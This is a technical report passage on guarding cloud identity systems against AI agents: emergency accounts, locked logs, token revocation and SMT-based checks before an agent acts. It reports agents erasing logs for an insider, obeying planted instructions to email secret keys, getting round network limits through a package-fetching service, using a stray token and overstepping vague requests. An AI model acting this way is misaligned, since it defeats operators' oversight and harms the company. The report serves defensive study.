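In the 90-day test, staff should sign in, perform an administrative task, confirm that the alerts fire, and check that nobody has registered a personal phone on the account. Microsoft asks for a further test whenever IT staff leave or change jobs. In its workshop guidance, Microsoft warns that a company that skips the tests may find during a crisis that the credentials have expired or somebody has disabled the accounts. Microsoft also recommends in that guidance that companies replace the credentials every 90 days. Replacement is itself risky, so staff should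 test one account's new credential before replacing the other's.

Staggering the tests also helps staff discover problems sooner. If they test both accounts on the same day every 90 days, and an agent disables both at a random time, they will find out after 45 days on average. If they alternate, testing one account every 45 days, the average falls to about 22 days without any extra tests.

Microsoft describes an alert that searches the sign-in log for the emergency accounts and notifies administrators of any match. If an agent disables an idle emergency account, the search finds nothing because nobody has signed in. A company needs another alert for changes to the accounts, their roles and their group, which could notify administrators within minutes. Both alerts depend on logs reaching Azure Monitor, which was among the services affected when Microsoft lost customers' logs in September 2024.

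Auditors may not catch a disabled account either. Tenable's *1.1.2 (L1) Ensure two emergency access accounts have been defined* reproduces a Microsoft 365 rule from CIS, which publishes widely used security benchmarks. Two disabled accounts would satisfy that title's wording. The date and result of the last drill would be much better evidence that the company could recover.

### Logs that an agent cannot erase

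In May 2026, cybersecurity agencies from five countries jointly published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026). It describes a hypothetical agent that installs software updates and has broad permission to change files. A malicious insider asks the agent to apply a security patch everywhere and "clean up the firewall logs." The agent does both, although the insider has no authority over the logs. The agencies recommend running agents where they have no write access to logs, and holding any request to delete logs until a person approves it.

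AWS customers who divide their work among several accounts can keep the log of administrative actions out of reach of an agent that has complete control of a working account. The organisation's management account sets up a single log for all the accounts, and AWS delivers it to storage in an account used only for that purpose. Administrators of the other accounts can see that the log exists but can't stop or change it.

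An agent in the management account could stop the log with one command. AWS records that command before logging stops, so it can trigger an alert. Such an alert would not have caught the gap in OpenAI's audit log, because nobody there gave a command to stop recording. Regular test entries can reveal silent faults of that kind.

Once the records have arrived, a storage lock such as AWS's Object Lock can preserve them. In governance mode, anyone with a special permission can delete a locked file early, so the protection depends on who holds that permission. In compliance mode, not even the root user can delete the file early or shorten its lock period. The only way to destroy it early is to close the AWS account, which is a good reason to keep the archive in an account the agent cannot close.

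Compliance mode can also make a mistake impossible to undo. If an agent applies a ten-year lock to a folder of customers' personal data instead of the log archive, the company must pay to store the data for ten years and cannot comply if a customer exercises the right to erasure. A pre-execution check should treat setting such a lock as irreversible, even though it deletes nothing.

### Waiting periods, soft delete and shared approval

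Platforms protect other objects by delaying their destruction or by requiring a second person. The table gives common examples.

| Object | What happens after a request to delete or weaken it | Limit of the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| AWS encryption key | The key stops working at once, and AWS destroys it after 7 to 30 days unless somebody cancels | The caller chooses the period, unless the company has set a minimum |
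| Key or secret in Azure Key Vault | Staff can restore it for 7 to 90 days, depending on the vault's setting | Someone with permission to purge can destroy it early, unless purge protection is on |
| Google Cloud project | Its owner can restore it for 30 days | Google deletes some of the contents, including stored files, much sooner |
| AWS backup vault locked in compliance mode | AWS refuses to delete a backup before its term ends | Staff can still remove the lock during a trial period of at least three days |
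| Azure backup vault with a Resource Guard | Azure refuses dangerous changes until the guard's owner grants permission | It achieves nothing if one person controls both the vault and the guard |

Purge protection is one safeguard that upholds the guard invariant. A customer decides whether to turn it on, but once it is on, nobody can turn it off. An agent with every permission in the vault can delete a key, but staff can restore it until the retention period ends.

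The AWS waiting period for deleting a key is weaker, because an agent can choose seven days when the company expected 30. Staff may not notice in time if the key protects an archive they rarely open, so the company needs an alert on the deletion request itself.

AWS's sample key policy lets the same administrators schedule and cancel a key's deletion. This is convenient for people, because whoever notices a mistaken deletion can cancel it. An agent needs neither permission for most work, so removing both causes little disruption. Cancelling leaves the key disabled, so recovery instructions should include the command to re-enable it.

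A company should check what a waiting period covers. Under the Google Cloud rule, an administrator who restores a project on day 20 gets back the project and its settings but perhaps not the files stored in it. The deletion invariant applies to each protected object, so the company has to check the hold on the files separately.

Shared approval can help with recovery as well as prevent deletion. AWS lets a company name a team of approvers for an isolated backup vault. If the company loses access to the account that owns the vault, enough of these approvers can open it from another account. But they sign in through Identity Center, so approvers who relied on Identity Center in Northern Virginia could not have approved anything during the October 2025 outage.

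The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners suggest that several agents could jointly approve actions of moderate risk, with a person added when the stakes are high. Agents are probably a poor substitute for several people here, because two agents built on the same model and reading the same data are likely to make the same mistake. Similarly, Google's two generator controllers both relied on one false reading. A company should count such agents as a single approver unless it has evidence that their errors differ.

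### Withdrawing an agent's access

Revocation works best when the agent has its own account. If it runs under an administrator's account, people can stop it only by disabling that administrator, which lowers *N* during an emergency. According to Microsoft, its conditional access agent originally ran under the account of whoever enabled it. New installations get a separate identity by default, but older ones keep using that person's account until an administrator switches them, which cannot be reversed.

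Disabling an agent's account does not necessarily disable the tokens the agent already has. NIST's draft *Protecting Tokens and Assertions* (2025) explains why by comparing two designs. In a stateful system, each application checks with a central server whether a session is still valid, so administrators can end the session there. In a stateless system, the token contains everything the application needs, along with a digital signature, and the application never contacts the server. NIST notes that stateless systems handle large volumes of API calls better but are somewhat less secure because administrators have only a limited ability to revoke tokens. Agents work mainly through APIs, so they tend to use stateless systems.

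The delay varies widely between platforms. Entra ID's access tokens normally last 60 to 90 minutes. Some Microsoft services can receive notice when an administrator disables an account, and they reject its tokens within about 15 minutes. Microsoft issues tokens that last up to 28 hours for those services, because it doesn't rely on expiry to end access. On AWS, a program that assumes a role gets temporary credentials that last between 15 minutes and 12 hours.

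AWS customers can end these sessions early by adding a rule that denies every request made with credentials issued before a given time. Adding the rule is a permissions change, so someone with repair rights must be able to reach the control plane. If a company lets its night staff disable the agent's account but not add this rule, its *T*rev is up to 12 hours.

IDPro, a professional body for identity specialists, considers immediate revocation ideal and token lifetime most important where a company cannot revoke access immediately. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners go further and recommend credentials that expire when a job ends, a fresh cryptographic proof before every privileged call, and a central service that authorises each request. That would bring *T*rev close to zero. But if the central service fails, no agent can act, and neither can any administrator whose requests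 go through it, so emergency accounts need a route that does not depend on it.

These safeguards don't help if the agent can read the key that signs the tokens. NIST describes attackers who used a stolen signing key to forge tokens and took more than 60,000 emails from one US agency. Someone with such a key can create new credentials faster than administrators can revoke them, so the key has to be kept where no agent can access it.

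### What Microsoft's access-managing agents may change

Companies can build limits into the agents they make for managing access. Microsoft did this with its Conditional Access Optimization Agent, which reviews a company's sign-in rules. Microsoft's *Conditional Access Optimization Agent Settings* lists 11 permissions for the agent's identity. Ten only let it read data, and the other lets it create rules in report-only mode.

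Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about whether the agent can, by default, create report-only rules without asking. Microsoft says in the overview that it can, but says on the settings page that an administrator must allow it first. The difference does little harm because a report-only rule cannot lock anyone out, but customers should check the setting.

The product also seems able to do more than its listed permissions allow. If a company connects the agent to ServiceNow, a system for managing internal requests, the agent files each suggestion there as a change request and can make the change automatically once someone approves it. None of the 11 permissions would let the agent edit or switch on a live rule, so it presumably relies on some other authority for this step. A company that used the published list to work out what the agent can do would miss this ability. Anyone who can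 approve those requests in ServiceNow can also, in effect, change who is able to sign in.

New rules can take effect gradually. Microsoft's *Conditional Access Optimization Agent phased rollout* describes five phases, starting with small groups that the rule is unlikely to disrupt. An administrator starts each phase and can return to the previous one. If the rule blocks more than 10% of sign-ins, the rollout stops and the rule goes back to report-only mode. An earlier version also let the agent run the phases by itself on a schedule after an administrator accepted the plan.

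The 10% limit protects the workforce as a whole but would probably not stop a rollout that locked out every administrator. Suppose a phase covers 200 people who together sign in 400 times a day. If the rule blocks all three administrators, who each sign in twice, it blocks 1.5% of sign-ins and the rollout continues. Emergency accounts barely appear in the data because people use them only for drills and emergencies. A useful additional limit would stop the rollout if the rule blocked any account with repair rights.

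How the agent treats emergency accounts depends largely on what the customer tells it. Administrators can give it custom instructions in plain language, such as Microsoft's example of excluding the "Break Glass" group from any rule that requires multifactor authentication. A company that copied this instruction would still be exposed to the problem in the running example, because a rule that admits only company laptops may not require multifactor authentication. Microsoft's other example is safer because it excludes a named account from all rules. Microsoft says administrators can also add emergency accounts to a suggestion by chatting with the agent. The agent looks for rules with too many exceptions as well as rules with none.

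Such an instruction does not satisfy the guard invariant, because it relies on the agent to apply it correctly. Microsoft could enforce the exclusion outside the agent by refusing to switch on any rule that covers a registered emergency account. An administrator who wanted such a rule would then have to change the register first.

Some smaller features affect audit and revocation:

- Nobody can stop or pause a run once it has started, although runs usually take only a few minutes.
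- An administrator who approves adding people to a rule becomes the owner of a new group containing them, so the approval also gives that administrator a lasting power.
- Removing the agent deletes its record of activity and suggestions but leaves the rules it created. Staff should export that record first if they are investigating a fault.

Microsoft lists different limits for its other identity agents. The Access Review Agent recommends who should keep access, and the final decision is carried out under the human reviewer's identity. The Identity Risk Management Agent has read-only permissions. The Application Lifecycle Management Agent, still in preview, can create and disable applications under its own identity. Disabling them can be dangerous because an application that looks unused might be the one staff use to retrieve backups or receive alerts.

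Okta's rule that an agent can permanently delete only inactive accounts creates two steps but no waiting time between them.

### Advice from government and standards bodies

The US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) released the joint guidance on 1 May with the National Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Much of it corresponds to the five invariants. The agencies want to prohibit agents from changing their own privileges, and they want limits that agents cannot override. They also say that a system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. They give deleting critical records as an example of such an action.

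For rollback, they recommend keeping earlier versions of the agent so that a company can return to one that behaved well, but this does not undo rule changes the newer version has already made. Elsewhere they ask for reversibility after each task, which is closer to what the deletion invariant requires, but they do not say how long an action should remain reversible. They also set no maximum time for withdrawing an agent's access and no minimum number of people who must be able to make repairs, so a company could follow the guidance conscientiously and still be locked out if one hardware key broke.

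The agencies also tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Read literally, that rules out agents that can edit sign-in rules or disable accounts, which several vendors now sell. The agencies also give advice on high-impact actions, so they presumably expect some organisations to use such agents anyway. The restriction seems sensible for any company that has not yet tested its emergency accounts.

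NIST has so far mostly asked questions. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) sought comments on how to issue and revoke agents' keys, make their logs tamper-proof and link an agent's action to the person who authorised it. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. NIST has since published a summary of the comments and now takes feedback continuously, according to its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. In a post based on those comments, NIST says that many of the difficulties have troubled identity management for decades.

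More specific requirements may come from a second project, which adapts NIST's main catalogue of security controls to AI. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* proposes separate sets of controls for single agents and for groups of agents, among other uses. As of October 2026, the project page had a draft outline only for predictive AI. The new name follows an executive order of 29 September that tells US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", so searches for this work need both terms.

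### Failures that cross from one service to another

Suppose the small company adopts everything above. It locks its logs in compliance mode for a year, in a separate account, and encrypts them with its own key. An agent that removes unused keys finds that no running application uses this one and schedules its deletion. AWS accepts the request because the agent has permission, and destroys the key 30 days later. The storage lock has kept every file, but nobody can read them.

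Both services worked correctly. The storage service guarantees that the files will remain, and the key service guarantees a waiting period. Only the customer knew that the logs were useless without the key. The outages at Cloudflare and AWS were similar because sign-in routes that looked separate shared a component.

Platforms enforce the deletion invariant better than the access invariant for a related reason. A rule such as "Nobody may delete this file before 1 June" concerns one object that the provider controls completely, so the provider can apply it in the same way for every customer. The value of *N* depends on facts outside the platform, such as who holds which hardware key and whether two keys are in the same safe. A provider could count the accounts that have repair rights and work without federation, and refuse changes that take the number below a threshold the customer sets. That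 would be more useful than a rule protecting the last administrator, but the customer would still have to supply the facts from outside the platform.

Documentation is better evidence of what a provider intends than of how the product behaves. A company can test most of these safeguards in an afternoon, using a spare account that contains nothing valuable. Staff try to shorten a lock, purge a protected key and remove the last owner, and note which requests the platform refuses. They then disable a test agent's account and measure *T*rev by timing how long its old token keeps working.

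## Software that checks an agent's action before it runs

A cloud platform cannot determine who holds which hardware key, so a company that wants to enforce the access invariant has to run its own check between the agent and the platform. Much of the software for this already exists. AWS has tools that prove facts about access rules in a fraction of a second, and researchers published several designs in 2025 and 2026 for checking each action of an AI agent. Most of these tools check for access that somebody should not have, so a company has to add a test that the people who make repairs would keep their access.

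### From request to record

Suppose the small company's agent decides to disable E2, which nobody has used for months. A pre-execution check could handle the request in six steps:

1. The agent sends the request to the check. It cannot change the platform directly, because only a separate program, the executor, has the credentials to do so.
2. The check puts the request into a fixed form that states who is asking, the operation, the target and every parameter.
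3. It reads the current state and computes the state that the action would produce, which differs only in that E2 is disabled.
4. It tests the five invariants. Two tests fail here: E2 is one of the safeguards that the agent must not touch, and without it only one person could make repairs if the sign-in service went down.
5. It allows the action, refuses it or sends it to a person. In this case it refuses and gives the agent the reason.
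6. It records the request and the decision in an archive that the agent cannot reach. For an approved action, the executor waits until the archive confirms the record, and then acts.

Reading the state, testing it and making the change must form a single step, or a second agent could change the state in between.

The request's fixed form leaves no detail open, as Wu and colleagues require, which prevents the agent from getting approval for one action and carrying out another. The check then computes a fingerprint of the request, a short string that changes if any detail changes. If the agent swaps one account for another after approval, the fingerprints no longer match and the executor does nothing.

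Some requests have no clear answer because a fact is missing or the analysis runs out of time. In Wu and colleagues' design, a piece of evidence can be valid, unknown, missing, expired or contradictory, and only valid evidence counts towards approval. An access check should be equally strict and send doubtful cases to a person. If it allowed them, an agent could get a bad rule through by making it too complicated to analyse.

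Rhodes and Kang (2026) prove in *Proof of Execution* that waiting for the archive gives a complete record. They assume that only the executor's credentials can change the system, that the executor gets a sealed acknowledgement from the log before each change, and that nobody has stolen the log's signing key. Under these assumptions, every change is recorded before it happens, which is the audit invariant with *δ* set to zero. Each entry also contains a fingerprint of the previous one, so anyone who alters an old entry breaks the chain.

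### How access rules become logic

To test the invariants, the check has to determine what a set of access rules permits. This is hard to work out by reading the rules, because they contain exceptions and wildcards (symbols that stand for any text) and can override one another. AWS notes that most development teams test their rules with particular questions, such as "Can Alice view this document?", and that this catches only obvious mistakes.

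A policy analyser covers every possible request at once by turning the rules into a logical formula. AWS's analyser, Zelkova, describes a request by variables for the person, the action and the resource, with further variables for conditions such as the network address. Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, give the translation. AWS allows a request if at least one "allow" statement matches it and no "deny" statement does:

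(allow₁ ∨ allow₂ ∨ …) ∧ ¬(deny₁ ∨ deny₂ ∨ …).

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver then looks for values that make a formula true, or proves that none exist. The theories are built-in rules about things such as text strings and whole numbers, which plain true-or-false logic lacks.

Backes and colleagues use a university course as an example. Policy *X* lets students read the exam, and lets teaching assistants read the exam and the answers. Policy *Y* lets everybody read everything in the course folder, except that students may not read the answers. Zelkova checks whether *Y* allows everything *X* allows by looking for a request that satisfies *X* ∧ ¬*Y*, and finds none. The reverse check, *Y* ∧ ¬*X*, has many solutions, such as a stranger reading the class roster. *Y* opens the folder to the public, even though its ban on students reading the answers makes it look careful.

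A company can state its own requirements in the same way, by writing policies that serve as limits. An upper limit lists everything that anyone may be allowed to do, and the solver looks for a request that the real rules allow but the limit does not. A lower limit lists what must stay possible. Backes and colleagues describe both uses, though most of their examples are upper limits. One AWS service uses a lower limit to make sure that new customers have the permissions it needs.

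The solver also catches differences that a human reader would probably miss. In one example, a message queue accepts messages only from a specific source. A second version of the rule adds "ForAllValues" to the condition. The new condition means "if the request has a source, it must be this one", so a request with no source also meets it, and anybody can send messages to the queue.

Wildcards make the general problem PSPACE-complete, but real policies are usually easy to analyze. In a sample of one million questions, Zelkova answered 99% within 160 milliseconds. It runs several solvers in parallel and takes the first answer, because a small change to a formula can prevent a particular solver from ever finishing a problem it would otherwise solve quickly. If all the solvers time out, or a policy contains something Zelkova cannot handle, it returns "unknown". When the paper appeared in 2018,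 AWS was running Zelkova between a few million and tens of millions of times a day.

### From Zelkova to Access Analyzer and Cedar

Many customers do not know what property to ask a solver about. In the 2020 HCSS conference talk *One-click Automated Reasoning in Amazon Web Services*, AWS staff listed getting users to specify correctness among the difficulties of bringing automated reasoning to market. Their answer was IAM Access Analyzer, which is built on Zelkova and does not require customers to specify a property. *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies* explains that the tool condenses a policy into a short list of statements about who has access, so the customer only has to decide whether the list is right.

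AWS has since added specific checks, such as whether a policy makes a resource public or grants access that the customer has ruled out. Customers can run some of these checks on a proposed change before deploying it. The tutorial agent that trims unused permissions uses this kind of check.

Analysing one policy at a time can give wrong answers, because a request often depends on several. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a role called Ace in one company's account that wants to read photos in another company's storage. The owner of the photos trusts Ace's company without naming Ace, and Ace's administrator has given Ace permission, so AWS allows the request. The owner's policy doesn't mention Ace, so a program that required each policy to allow the request on its own would wrongly report that the request is denied. A program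 can also make the opposite error, reporting that access is allowed when one policy grants it but a deny statement in another takes it away. That error is worse for the access invariant, because the program would count an administrator who cannot get in.

Barnett and colleagues built an analyser that follows these chains of permission. On a million requests, its median time was 182 milliseconds, and it answered 99% within 349 milliseconds. It handles about two million requests a week inside AWS. One team at Amazon uses it to check proposed changes to organisation-wide rules. The team's tool tests whether the new rules would allow something forbidden and whether they would remove permissions that applications need. The second test is the closest published check to the access invariant that is in daily use.

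AWS also designed a new rule language, Cedar, so that analysis would be easier. A Cedar rule either permits or forbids something, nothing is possible unless a rule permits it, and a "forbid" always wins. A company could protect its emergency accounts with one rule:

`forbid(principal == Agent::"directory-agent", action, resource in Group::"EmergencyAccess");`

*Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) describes a sound, complete and decidable translation of rules into solver formulas. This means that if two sets of rules differ, the solver can always find the difference, and every difference it reports is real. For the paper's example applications, translation and solving together took 75.1 milliseconds on average.

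Their worked example involves a mistake that removes access. In a to-do list program, one rule lets everyone create lists and see the lists they own, and a separate rule stops interns from creating any. Someone merges the two into a single rule that mistakenly bars interns from both actions. The solver reports that the versions differ and gives the case of Aaron, an intern who could see their own lists before the merge but not after. It finds this without anyone having to think of testing what interns can see.

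Cutler and colleagues also wrote a mathematical model of Cedar in Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. They proved, for example, that a misspelt attribute cannot cause an error in a rule that has passed Cedar's validator. According to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), Cedar ignores any rule that causes an error, so although a faulty "permit" rule grants no access, a faulty "forbid" rule stops blocking it. A company that protects its emergency accounts with a "forbid" rule should therefore refuse to install any rule that has not passed the validator.

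### What a permissions check misses

Disabling E2 grants nobody new access, and neither does applying the laptop rule to E1 and E2. If a company checks only whether a change grants new access, an agent could take either action, or even lock out the entire staff.

A lower limit works better. The company could require that E1 and E2 always have permission to assign roles, and an analyser would reject any rule that removed it. But a disabled account may still have all its permissions listed, so the company must also include each account's status in the requirement. The laptop rule would still pass, because it causes harm only when laptop management is down, and the analysers work with requests and rules, not component failures. The solvers behind them can still check what happens when a component fails if the company includes the components in the formula.

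### The access invariant as a solver query

Let *S*, *M*, *K*₁ and *K*₂ be true when the sign-in service, laptop management, E1's key and E2's key are down. The accounts then work under these conditions:

- *A*₁, *A*₂ and *A*₃ (the three administrators) are each true if ¬*S* ∧ ¬*M*.
- *E*₁ is true if ¬*K*₁.
- *E*₂ is true if ¬*K*₂.

The question is whether there is a component whose failure leaves fewer than two people with repair rights. Each account belongs to a different person with a different credential, so counting accounts is enough. The company asks the solver for values such that

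at most one of *S*, *M*, *K*₁, *K*₂ is true, **and** at most one of *A*₁, *A*₂, *A*₃, *E*₁, *E*₂ is true.

Before the agent acts, the solver reports that no such values exist. A person can check this by hand. If *S* or *M* is true, both keys are fine, so E1 and E2 both work. If neither is true, all three administrators can sign in. Either way, at least two people can make repairs, so the invariant holds.

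The agent now proposes to disable E2, and the check replaces the condition for *E*₂ with "false". This time the solver finds values that fit, such as these:

| Variable | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| *S* | true | The company sign-in service is down |
| *M*, *K*₁, *K*₂ | false | Everything else works |
| *A*₁, *A*₂, *A*₃ | false | No administrator can sign in |
| *E*₁ | true | The person with E1's key can make repairs |
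| *E*₂ | false | The agent has disabled the account |

The check can turn this into a sentence for the agent or an administrator: "If the sign-in service fails, only one person can make repairs." A solver stops at the first set of values it finds. To get the others, the check adds the condition ¬*S* and runs the solver again, which returns *M*. When the check adds ¬*M* as well, the solver finds no more. Two components have therefore become dangerous, and the company would have missed one if the check had stopped after the first result.

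For the laptop rule, the check adds ¬*M* to the conditions for both emergency accounts. The solver then returns *M* alone, which is now enough to leave nobody with access.

With four components, a simple program that counts *N* for each one would work as well as a solver. A solver becomes useful when the company wants to plan for several failures at once. If the query allows two components to be down, the company fails the check even before the agent acts, because losing both the sign-in service and E1's key leaves only E2. With a third emergency account, at least two people remain after any pair of failures. The company can check this by changing one number in the query and adding one account, without listing the pairs itself.

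Shared accounts and keys make the query longer. In that case, the company lists every route to repair rights, meaning one person using one credential on one account. It then lists every pair of routes that share no person, credential or account, and asks whether a failure could break at least one route in every pair. Even with fifty routes, a modern solver can check this with little computation.

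The conditions are the weak point, because somebody has to write down that an administrator needs laptop management. A better check would derive this from the sign-in rules. It would translate a rule that admits only certified laptops into a formula, as Zelkova does with its rules, and express "laptop management is down" as the statement that no laptop has a valid certificate. Editing the rule would then change the query automatically. Neither Zelkova nor the Cedar analyser does this, but it needs no new mathematics.

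### Checks built for AI agents

Researchers' checks for agents differ mainly in what they cover. Several cover one request at a time. According to Wu and colleagues, companies can use the AgentSpec language to write rules, each with a trigger, a condition and a response, for agents that run code, control robots or drive cars. Progent checks the name and arguments of every tool call against a policy. When somebody changes that policy, Progent uses an SMT solver to determine whether the change narrows or widens the agent's permissions. It accepts narrower policies automatically and requires separate approval for wider ones.

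Progent's rule is sound for an agent's own powers, but it would be a mistake to apply it to the access rules that an agent edits for other people. An agent that closes one account after another makes the rules stricter each time, so a check that accepted any stricter rule would allow every lockout.

ToolGate, which Wu and colleagues also describe, is closer to the reasoning behind the invariants. It keeps a model of the current state, tests a condition on that state before each call, and tests another condition on the result before it updates the model. A company could use the first condition to check the access invariant. The second test comes too late to prevent damage, because the account is already disabled, but it would show that the model no longer matched the real system.

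The most detailed test results are for Omega, a system for running agents in the cloud. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, which is designed to protect agents from one another and from the cloud provider. Its policies can restrict which services an agent contacts, which functions it calls, what arguments it passes and how often it makes the calls. Omega translates these policies into Rego, the language of the policy engine Open Policy Agent, and evaluates them where the agent cannot change them.

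Bodea and colleagues tested five kinds of attack, with 20 user requests each, by planting malicious instructions in the agents' context. The instructions told an agent, for example, to email secret keys to an outsider or to buy two guitars when the user had asked for one. Between 90% and 100% of the attacks succeeded without a policy, and none succeeded with one. For one of the five kinds, this result depends on the user refusing to confirm a suspicious transfer. The researchers wrote a policy for each attack, so the result shows that a correct policy stops what it describes, but it provides little evidence about attacks that nobody foresaw.

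The tests also measured how often the agent made the correct tool call. With the largest model, GPT OSS 120B, it did so for 99% of requests in normal conditions. Malicious instructions reduced this to 71.2%, and the policy raised it to 81%, because the agent could try something else after a refusal. A check should therefore explain its refusals. With the smallest model, nearly three-quarters of requests under malicious instructions still failed despite the policy. Each policy check took about 40 milliseconds, compared with 1.67 seconds for the model to answer. The prototype did not yet include the hardware barrier that should separate agents from the policy engine.

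Other designs check facts that the request does not contain. In *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026), an agent declares what it wants to do and receives a random identifier. It then collects signed statements, which it cannot forge, from independent services. Each statement is bound to that identifier and valid for a short time. A hub verifies the signatures and applies a Cedar rule to the statements. To release new software, for instance, an agent needs proof that the tests passed, that two people approved the code and that a scan found no serious weakness. Salfeld-Nebgen has published a working prototype but no measurements.

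This design would suit the access invariant well. A separate service could run the solver query and sign the lowest value of *N*, and another could sign the date somebody last tested each hardware key. The Cedar rule would then only need to check that *N* is at least 2 and the tests are recent.

Proof of Execution is concerned with the whole course of a task. Rhodes and Kang define five conditions of their own, different from the five invariants here:

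- a valid contract authorised the task;
- a gateway approved each action within the contract's limits;
- nothing changed after a refusal;
- the chain of records is unbroken;
- the record includes the declared inputs that someone would need to replay the task.

Rhodes and Kang prove that if a record passes all five conditions and the task still broke its guarantees, somebody forged a signature, found two inputs with the same fingerprint, or ran the system in a way that violated a stated assumption. In tests on one machine, the design added about 2.7 milliseconds to a task. Over 10,000 trials of each attack, it rejected every record in which the researchers had bypassed the gateway or altered an entry, and it rejected no genuine record. Rhodes and Kang note that these results confirm the mechanism but don't measure security, because the attacks broke exactly what the conditions test.

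The most useful feature of Wu and colleagues' execution-boundary profile for an administrator is that it separates everyday rules from a root policy. Operators can change the everyday rules, but these can only add restrictions to the root policy. A company could put the five invariants in the root policy. In tests of a small program for money transfers, all 49 checks of decisions and permissions gave the specified results. All 100 races in which one process tried to use a permission while another revoked it also ended in a valid state.

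Amazon also uses Cedar in a policy layer for agents. The proofs about Cedar apply to the meaning of its rules, but they cannot show that an agent has no way to reach its tools without going through this layer.

| Design | What it checks | What a pass does not establish |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | Conditions that the company attaches to an agent's actions | That the conditions cover every harmful action |
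| Progent | The name and arguments of a tool call, and changes to the agent's policy | That other people keep their access |
| ToolGate | The modelled state before a call, and the result afterwards | That the model matches the real system |
| Omega | Destination, function, arguments and number of calls | That the policy suits the task |
| Salfeld-Nebgen's attestations | Signed facts from independent services | That the facts are true |
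| Proof of Execution | Approval, limits and an unbroken record | That the contract was a wise one |
| Execution-boundary profile | One exact action against current rules and evidence | That every action goes through the check |

None of these designs counts the people who could still make repairs. Most would let a company require such a count, but the company would have to do the counting itself.

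### Wrong rules, faulty checkers and missing facts

A checker enforces the rules it is given, even when they are wrong. If a company means to limit deletions but misspells the function's name, a checker that does not verify the name will count calls to a function that does not exist, and the limit will never apply. Experts make such mistakes too. In one figure in the paper by Backes and colleagues, the formula printed as the translation of a policy for reading files is about listing them. Rhodes and Kang acknowledge that a contract that authorises harm will produce a harmful task with a valid record.

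This is a serious objection to systems that need a new policy for every task. It is a weaker objection to the five invariants, which are few, short and the same every day. It is practical for a company to have two people write each one separately, then use a solver to search for any state where the two versions give different results.

The checker may also have bugs, like the audit tool that let Facebook disconnect its own network. Cedar's developers proved their theorems about a model written in Lean, but the program that makes the decisions is written in Rust, so they ran both on large numbers of random inputs and compared the answers. Barnett and colleagues compared their model, the real AWS software, and a program that followed AWS's documentation. The model and the software agreed on all of the roughly 1,500 tests. The documentation was wrong or incomplete in two cases, and a checker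 built from it would have had the same errors. AWS then corrected the documentation.

When a solver finds a dangerous failure, it supplies the values, and a few lines of code can confirm them. Its report that no such failure exists deserves less trust because there is no equally simple way to check it, and this is the answer that lets the action run. For single failures, the company can have a second program count *N* for every component and allow the action only if both programs find no dangerous failure. The count takes almost no time, and the two programs are unlikely to share a bug if different people wrote them.

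Missing dependencies are harder to deal with. In the query above, E1 needs only its key. If the key is in a building whose electronic door relies on the sign-in service, the correct condition is ¬*K*₁ ∧ ¬*S*. With that correction, the company fails the test before the agent has done anything, because a sign-in failure leaves only E2. The solver cannot detect a dependency that is missing from the query. Rhodes and Kang have the same problem with undeclared inputs, and their theorem includes it as a probability of failure that the company has to keep low by other means. For access control, the company does this through drills. When a drill or outage reveals a dependency, the company adds a condition to the query, and the check applies it to every later action.

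An agent can also bypass the check by finding a credential that works without it, such as the token that the agent at PocketOS found in an unrelated file. *Proof of Execution* rightly states that no credential outside the executor should be able to change anything. Emergency accounts are a necessary exception, so their keys must be physical objects that no program can read.

Indirect routes are harder to find than stray tokens. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) recounts how agents in OpenAI's internal tests got around limits on their network access by using a permitted service that fetches software packages, which made outside requests on their behalf. The paper treats this as a failure to put every route through the check, not as evidence that such checks are useless. That is fair, but covering every route takes a lot of work, because a company has to count the powers of each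 such go-between as the agent's own.

Finally, some rules that people care about have no precise meaning. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* gives "do not share sensitive data" and "do not take harmful actions" as examples, and argues that what counts as sensitive or harmful depends on context in a way that formal policy languages cannot express. Using a second language model as the judge does not solve this, because nobody can prove what it will decide and an attacker can try to mislead it too.

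Sometimes a company can replace a vague word with a definition that is good enough, as AWS did with "public". *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control* (D'Antoni, 2024) explains that AWS looks in a policy for a small set of trusted accounts, networks and users, and calls the policy public if it gives access to anyone outside that set. A policy that names a large block of internet addresses can look public if each address counts as a separate party, so the definition had to handle such blocks carefully. Zelkova can test whether a policy meets this definition, and customers can switch on the protection without defining anything themselves.

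The five invariants avoid most vague words. "At least two people" and "14 days" are precise, and the deletion invariant refers to a list of protected objects, not to "important" ones. But whoever writes the list still has to decide which objects are important. A language model could draft it from a company's documents, but nothing guarantees that the model would translate ordinary language into formal rules correctly. A person should read the draft and use the analyser to generate examples of what the draft would let the agent delete.

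## Experiments on agents, checks, approval and undo

To decide how closely to check its agent, a company needs to know how often agents overstep and how much each kind of protection helps. Experiments can measure both because researchers set the tasks and count every outcome, whereas incident reports leave out the tasks that went well.

### How often agents go beyond a vague request

Administrators often give instructions such as "delete the old branches" without listing the branches. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested what agents do with such requests. They built 69 tasks from the daily work of software and operations teams, such as rolling back a release, silencing an alert or shortening the time a system keeps its debugging logs. They wrote 32 versions of each instruction, 2,208 in all, varying how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they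 identified the target, and whether the change affected a contained system or a shared one. The system stayed the same, so any difference in behaviour came from the wording.

The agents worked in isolated containers and could act without asking. After each run, a program compared the system with its earlier state. A run counted as an overstep if the agent changed the wrong object or did more than the task required.

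| Agent program and model | Safe success | Overstep | Overstep, as a share of runs in which the agent acted | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 27.9% | 58% | 38.3% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 32.2% | 56% | 10.5% |
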